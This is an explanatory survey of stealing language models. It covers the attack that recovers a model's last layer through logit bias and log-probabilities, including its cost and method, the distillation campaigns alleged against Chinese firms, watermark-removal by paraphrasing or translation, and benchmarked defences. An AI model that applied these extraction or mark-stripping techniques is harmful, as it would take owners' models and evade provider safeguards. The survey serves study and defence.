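Many services now adapt a public model by adding a small set of privately trained weights. *When Do PEFT Adaptations Leak Structure?* (Yao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents a provenance test for such services. An auditor sends the same inputs to the service and to the public model, subtracts one set of scores from the other, and compares the pattern of differences with the pattern for a known private version.

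The test had to distinguish a specific version of a model from others with the same design and task that had been trained separately. It ranked a true match above a false one 94% of the time. At a threshold intended to catch 95% of true matches, it also accepted 10% of the false ones. These figures come from only five services. The auditor must know the exact public model. The method did little better than chance when the service returned only labels.

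This test checks whether another service uses the same trained weights. It could help an owner whose weights file has leaked, but the experiments do not show that it would recognise a new model trained on the original model's answers.

### Evidence in a legal dispute

A statistical match supports the claim that one model derives from another, but it does not show who made the copy, whether they obtained it through queries or a leaked file, or whether the copying broke a law or contract. Query records that connect the suspect model's developers to a large set of unusual requests could help answer these questions, as could evidence that the copy repeats false answers the service gave to only one account.

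The law on model copying is less developed than the statistical methods for proving it. Maini and colleagues cite an argument that extraction may fall under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers. But an attacker may have an ordinary, paid account. Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2025 that how extraction affects intellectual property rights remained underexplored.

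A court could also misread the p-value as the probability that the accused is innocent. If an owner tests many models and few of them are copies, most matches may be false, for the same reason that most alarms about customers' queries are false. A match is stronger evidence if the owner had a separate reason to suspect that model and chose the inputs and threshold before testing it.

Presenting the evidence can make it useless in later disputes. Anyone who learns a watermark's secret mark can block inputs that contain it or retrain a copy to ignore it. Dataset inference may also reveal private records to the operator of the suspected copy. The owner can limit the damage by registering several separate sets of secret inputs and revealing only one in each dispute.

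## Extraction from deployed language models

A language model is a classifier with very many classes. It reads a text and computes a logit for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The service converts the logits to probabilities, uses them to pick a token, adds it to the text, and repeats.

Attackers can extract a language model in the same two ways as any other neural network. They can calculate its weights from precise scores, which has so far revealed one layer of commercial models, or train a copy on its answers. By 2026, the United States and China were in a political dispute over the second method.

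### Recovering the last layer

Attacks that measure bends in a ReLU network's output do not work on commercial language models, partly because the input is text, which an attacker cannot change by tiny amounts. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) therefore started from the network's last layer instead of its first.

Before its last layer, a language model summarises the text $p$ as a list of $h$ numbers, the hidden state $g(p)$. The last layer multiplies this list by a table of weights $W$, which has one row per token, to get the logits:

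$$z = W g(p)$$

The number $h$, called the hidden width, is much smaller than the vocabulary. The smallest LLaMA model, for instance, has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Its 32,000 logits therefore depend on only 4,096 numbers, which limits the combinations of logits it can produce.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden width of two. Three prompts give the hidden states (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 5), but the attacker sees only the answers.

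| Token | Weights (hidden) | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| D | 2, −1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The third answer is twice the first plus the second. Every further answer will also be a combination of the first two, so the attacker can infer that the width is two. For a real model, the attacker collects answers to slightly more than $h$ prompts and counts how many are independent. Rounding errors keep the later answers from being exact combinations of the earlier ones, so the attacker uses a singular value decomposition, which finds the directions in which the answers vary and measures how much they vary along each. The variation drops sharply after the $h$-th direction.

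The same answers also reveal the last layer, up to a linear change. In the example, the attacker can use the first two answers as the two columns of a substitute layer. With hidden states of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1), this layer gives exactly the same logits as the original. In general, the attacker obtains $WG$, where $G$ is an unknown invertible table of $h \times h$ numbers, and the change cancels out if the hidden states change in the opposite way:

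$$(WG)\,(G^{-1}g(p)) = W g(p)$$

Carlini and colleagues first tested the method on six public models, whose weights they could check. For five of them, its estimate of the width was off by at most one. For GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768 because the model's hidden states vary in only 757 directions. After the best linear alignment with the true weights, the typical error in the recovered weights was between 0.00003 and 0.0006, compared with 0.02 for random weights.

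The attack can also work on other classifiers if they have more classes than neurons in the last hidden layer and return all their scores precisely. An image classifier with 1,000 classes and 512 such neurons would be vulnerable. The same classifier with only ten classes would not be, because an attacker cannot use ten scores to detect a layer wider than ten neurons.

### What the attack cost

Commercial services did not return all the logits. At the time, OpenAI's interface returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens, and it let users add a number, the logit bias, to the logits of tokens they chose. Customers use this bias to encourage or suppress particular words, but an attacker can use it to bring unlikely tokens into the top five. If a bias of 10 puts a token's log-probability 6 above that of the usual top token, its logit without the bias is 4 below the top token's.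 Each query reveals four such differences, so an attacker can cover the whole vocabulary by repeating the query with different tokens.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues attacked five of its models. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct.

| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
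| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Finding the width is cheaper than extracting the whole layer because the attacker needs the logits of only slightly more than $h$ tokens for each prompt, rather than those of every token in the vocabulary. To keep the weights secure, the researchers did not extract the full layers of the last three models. OpenAI also asked them not to publish the widths of the two most recent models.

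Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness and estimated the hidden dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096. They also pointed out that the set of logits a model can produce is a kind of signature, which customers can use to check which model a service is running and whether the provider has changed it without notice. An owner could use the signature to detect whether another company's service runs on stolen weights. It would probably not expose a model trained on the original model's answers, since that model would have its own last layer.

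The last layer holds a small share of a language model's weights, about 131 million or roughly 2% in the smallest LLaMA model. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning this layer, although the model's width gives a rough idea of its size, and the layer might help with other attacks.

*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) examines why the attack stops at the last layer. In a toy model, the hidden state varied in only 8 of its 64 possible directions across the texts used. This meant that 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one part of the layer below could change without affecting any output, so no number of queries would reveal them. The result shows that the obstacle may be a lack of information in the outputs rather than the lack of a technique, but a toy model cannot prove that the lower layers of a commercial model are safe.

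### How providers changed their interfaces

Carlini and colleagues notified the providers in December 2023. In a blog post also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), they write that Google introduced its protections after the standard 90-day disclosure period and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both companies restricted the use of log-probabilities and logit bias in the same query. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had never offered logit bias and was not vulnerable.

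These restrictions made the attack more expensive but still possible. With logit bias alone, an attacker can raise a token's logit until the model chooses that token, and the bias required reveals the original gap between its logit and the top one. Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attack using both logit bias and log-probabilities is ten times cheaper. Their best method without log-probabilities needed 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query with them.

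Adding noise to the logits protects the weights better than it protects the width. In Khilar's toy model, the width of 64 could still be recovered when the noise was as large as the logits, while the error in the recovered weights grew in proportion to the noise. Carlini and colleagues also propose that the owner disguise the width by adding extra columns to the last layer and feeding them random numbers too small to affect the answers noticeably. In a demonstration, this made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024.

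In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues show that 20 log-probabilities from a single query are enough to identify the number format in which a model computes its logits. The softmax shifts all the logits by the same amount, so the researchers searched for the shift that turns the returned values back into numbers the format can represent. They found that OpenAI had moved from 32-bit logits in GPT-4 to a 16-bit format in GPT-4o.

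### The campaigns that US companies describe

An attacker can train a copy of a language model using only the text of its answers. Each token in an answer serves as a label for the text before it, so an answer of 500 tokens gives the attacker 500 labelled examples. The attacker usually starts from a capable model and uses these examples to improve particular skills, such as programming.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude. According to the report, the companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, violating Anthropic's terms of service and its ban on commercial use in China.

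| Company | Exchanges | Main targets according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Programming, use of software tools |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tools, programming, images |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive answers |

On average, each account made about 700 exchanges, which would not be unusual for an honest customer. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns by patterns across accounts, including repetitive prompts about a few valuable skills, shared payment methods and synchronised timing. Commercial resellers supplied much of the access, and one ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the campaign's queries with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to the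 new model within 24 hours.

Anthropic attributes the campaigns to the three companies "with high confidence", based on internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, observations by other firms. It did not publish these records, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. Anthropic also has a stake because it competes with the three companies and uses the campaigns to argue for US restrictions on chip exports.

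Other US companies made similar complaints that month. OpenAI told lawmakers in a memo that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on its models and disguising its methods, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). The Decoder reports that Google described a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model. Several of the accusations concern the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. Companies try to protect this reasoning because it is especially useful as training material.

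### The US government's advisory

In April 2026, a White House memorandum described "deliberate, industrial-scale" campaigns by foreign entities based mainly in China, according to the think tank CNAS (2026). In a joint advisory on distillation that September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from US models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and consider DeepSeek's published training cost of 5.6 million dollars misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained this way.

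The advisory lists the models that DeepSeek allegedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but both came out after mid-2025, and DeepSeek had released R1 early that year. At most, these two models could have been used to train later versions of DeepSeek's models.

The agencies recommend that companies look for suspicious accounts, share information with each other and with cloud providers, and subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers. Sharing information could expose campaigns that spread their queries over many providers, as the accused companies allegedly did. Altering answers is riskier, because it would also affect customers flagged by mistake.

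### The case on the other side

Distillation is not illegal in itself, and AI companies routinely distill their own large models into cheaper ones. Anthropic and the US agencies both acknowledge that it has legitimate uses. The dispute is about distilling another company's model without permission. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its models' answers to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms have a similar restriction. Breaking such terms is not the same as stealing intellectual property, and opening accounts under false identities is a separate legal question.

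The two governments discussed the matter in Chengdu in July 2026, according to a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). US officials warned that some of the activity could amount to intellectual property theft. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitments.

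Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that some researchers describe the practice openly. In a 2024 paper, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train an Alibaba model. The team warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work.

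Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the developers' work called it only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that the benefits vary greatly by skill and can be large where a developer has no full training process of its own.

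The numbers of exchanges do not settle the question. The Shanghai team's 10,750 examples show that developers consider even small collections useful for refining an existing model, but such a collection explains little about how the developer built the underlying model. Anthropic's figure for DeepSeek also covers only one of the services that DeepSeek allegedly used.

Hsiao (2026) points out in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that companies in both countries also build on each other's work. Prominent US developers base products on Chinese open models. This differs from the alleged campaigns because the makers of open models publish the weights for others to use.

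### Anthropic's measures and the 90 to 99% estimate

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* reported early evidence that new measures had reduced the data harvested from Claude by around 90 to 99%. The company says it is concerned because distillation lets competitors approach its models' abilities at a fraction of the cost, and because the resulting models have in practice lacked comparable safeguards against misuse, for example in biology and hacking.

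The measures focus on Claude's reasoning. In a test by Anthropic, a model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. A model trained on summaries of the reasoning solved 71.8%. The Chinese journalist 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, describes three layers of protection:

- Access limits make the reasoning harder to reach. Customers with newly created accounts cannot edit Claude's record of a conversation, older Claude models cannot read the reasoning of newer ones, and one model's reasoning is available only to the organisation that requested it.
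- A two-stage classifier looks for attempts to extract the reasoning and blocks them. Anthropic puts its false-alarm rate below 0.1%.
- Accounts that keep trying get stricter usage limits, and since 24 September 2026 customers have had to pay for blocked requests.

Anthropic has also closed tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of the start of an attack. These protections affect honest customers too. If the false-alarm rate applies to single requests, the classifier could block up to 1 in 1,000 legitimate requests, and customers would still pay for the blocked requests. Some developers had to adapt their software. Anthropic says it gave up "meaningful" revenue by turning away distillers. It also says that a company acting alone may drive them to a competitor with weaker protection.

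The estimated reduction of 90 to 99% covers only reasoning tokens. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report, says that "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers", in Anthropic's words, had become 10 to 100 times lower. The figure does not cover ordinary answers, from which a competitor can also learn. In Anthropic's own test, the model trained on summaries was only 8.6 percentage points worse than the one trained on the full reasoning. Anthropic also cannot count the tokens taken by distillers it has not recognised, and its figure does not measure what distillers collected from other companies or how good their models became.

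### Testing defences across attacks

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, an October 2026 benchmark by Liu and colleagues, independently compares such protections. It covers six attacks, ten defences and two ways of rewriting protected answers to remove hidden marks. The attackers receive only text.

Liu and colleagues compared the attacks using a public model with 70 billion parameters as the target and one with 8 billion as the starting point for every copy. Each attacker sent 1,000 queries. The table shows the copies' average accuracy on six tests of knowledge and reasoning, and how closely their answers to open questions resembled the target's, on a scale where 1 means identical.

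| Attack | How the copy learns | Accuracy | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | Directly from the answers | 61.10% | 0.337 |
| SODA | From preferring the target's answers to its own | 61.12% | 0.338 |
| Model Leeching | From short answers taken out of the text | 61.05% | 0.073 |
| QEDKS | From answers to generated follow-up questions | 59.10% | 0.349 |
| LoRD | From repeated comparisons with its own answers | 57.41% | 0.289 |
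| GAD | By trying to fool a second model that tells the two apart | 55.80% | 0.148 |

The simplest method, SeqKD, did about as well as any other. Model Leeching was nearly as accurate as SeqKD even though its answers hardly resembled the target's, so a copy can acquire a model's skills without imitating its style. The accuracies do not show how much the copies gained from the attack, because the smaller model was already capable beforehand.

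The researchers tested the defences on a different pair of models, with 72 and 7 billion parameters. Three of the defences are antidistillation methods, which alter the answers so that a copy learns less from them. ADS-C adapts one of these, antidistillation sampling, for classifiers. A classifier can keep its winning class and alter only the scores, but a text-only service returns just the chosen tokens, so it has to change the text that customers read. Antidistillation sampling weakened copies made with QEDKS but had little effect on those made with SeqKD or SODA. The second method, DOGe, also had mixed results. The third, Trace Rewriting, worked more consistently, but its effect was modest.

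How well the other defences worked depended just as much on the attack. Two query detectors recognised QEDKS's generated questions but could hardly tell SeqKD's queries, which came from existing collections of questions, from honest ones. Three methods hide a statistical mark in the model's answers so that copies trained on them will carry it too. One often left no detectable mark in the copies, and another sometimes produced a weaker signal in copies trained on marked answers than in copies trained on unmarked ones. A test for whether one model descends from another did not reliably rank real copies above unrelated models.

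The benchmark also tested attackers who rewrite the marked answers before training on them, by running them through a paraphrasing program or translating them into French and back. The table shows the accuracy of SeqKD copies. A copy trained on unmarked answers reached 58.29%.

| Marking method | Marked answers | Paraphrased | Translated and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADFP | 60.29% | 56.67% | 48.86% |
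| GINSEW | 56.31% | 56.17% | 51.11% |
| Radioactivity | 58.05% | 56.05% | 48.62% |

Both kinds of rewriting weakened the Radioactivity mark. Translation removed more of it but made the copy 9.4 points less accurate, compared with 2 points for paraphrasing. It is unclear from this test whether rewriting removes the marks left by the other two methods, because the SeqKD copies had not clearly inherited them.

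More queries did not reliably produce a more capable copy. When Liu and colleagues raised the budget from 100 to 10,000 queries, SeqKD's accuracy stayed about the same, SODA's rose slightly, and Model Leeching's and QEDKS's fell. Blocking 90% of a distiller's data may therefore reduce the benefit by much less than 90%. The experiment is only a rough guide to the alleged campaigns, because MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are 1,300 times the largest budget tested and were concentrated on a few difficult skills.
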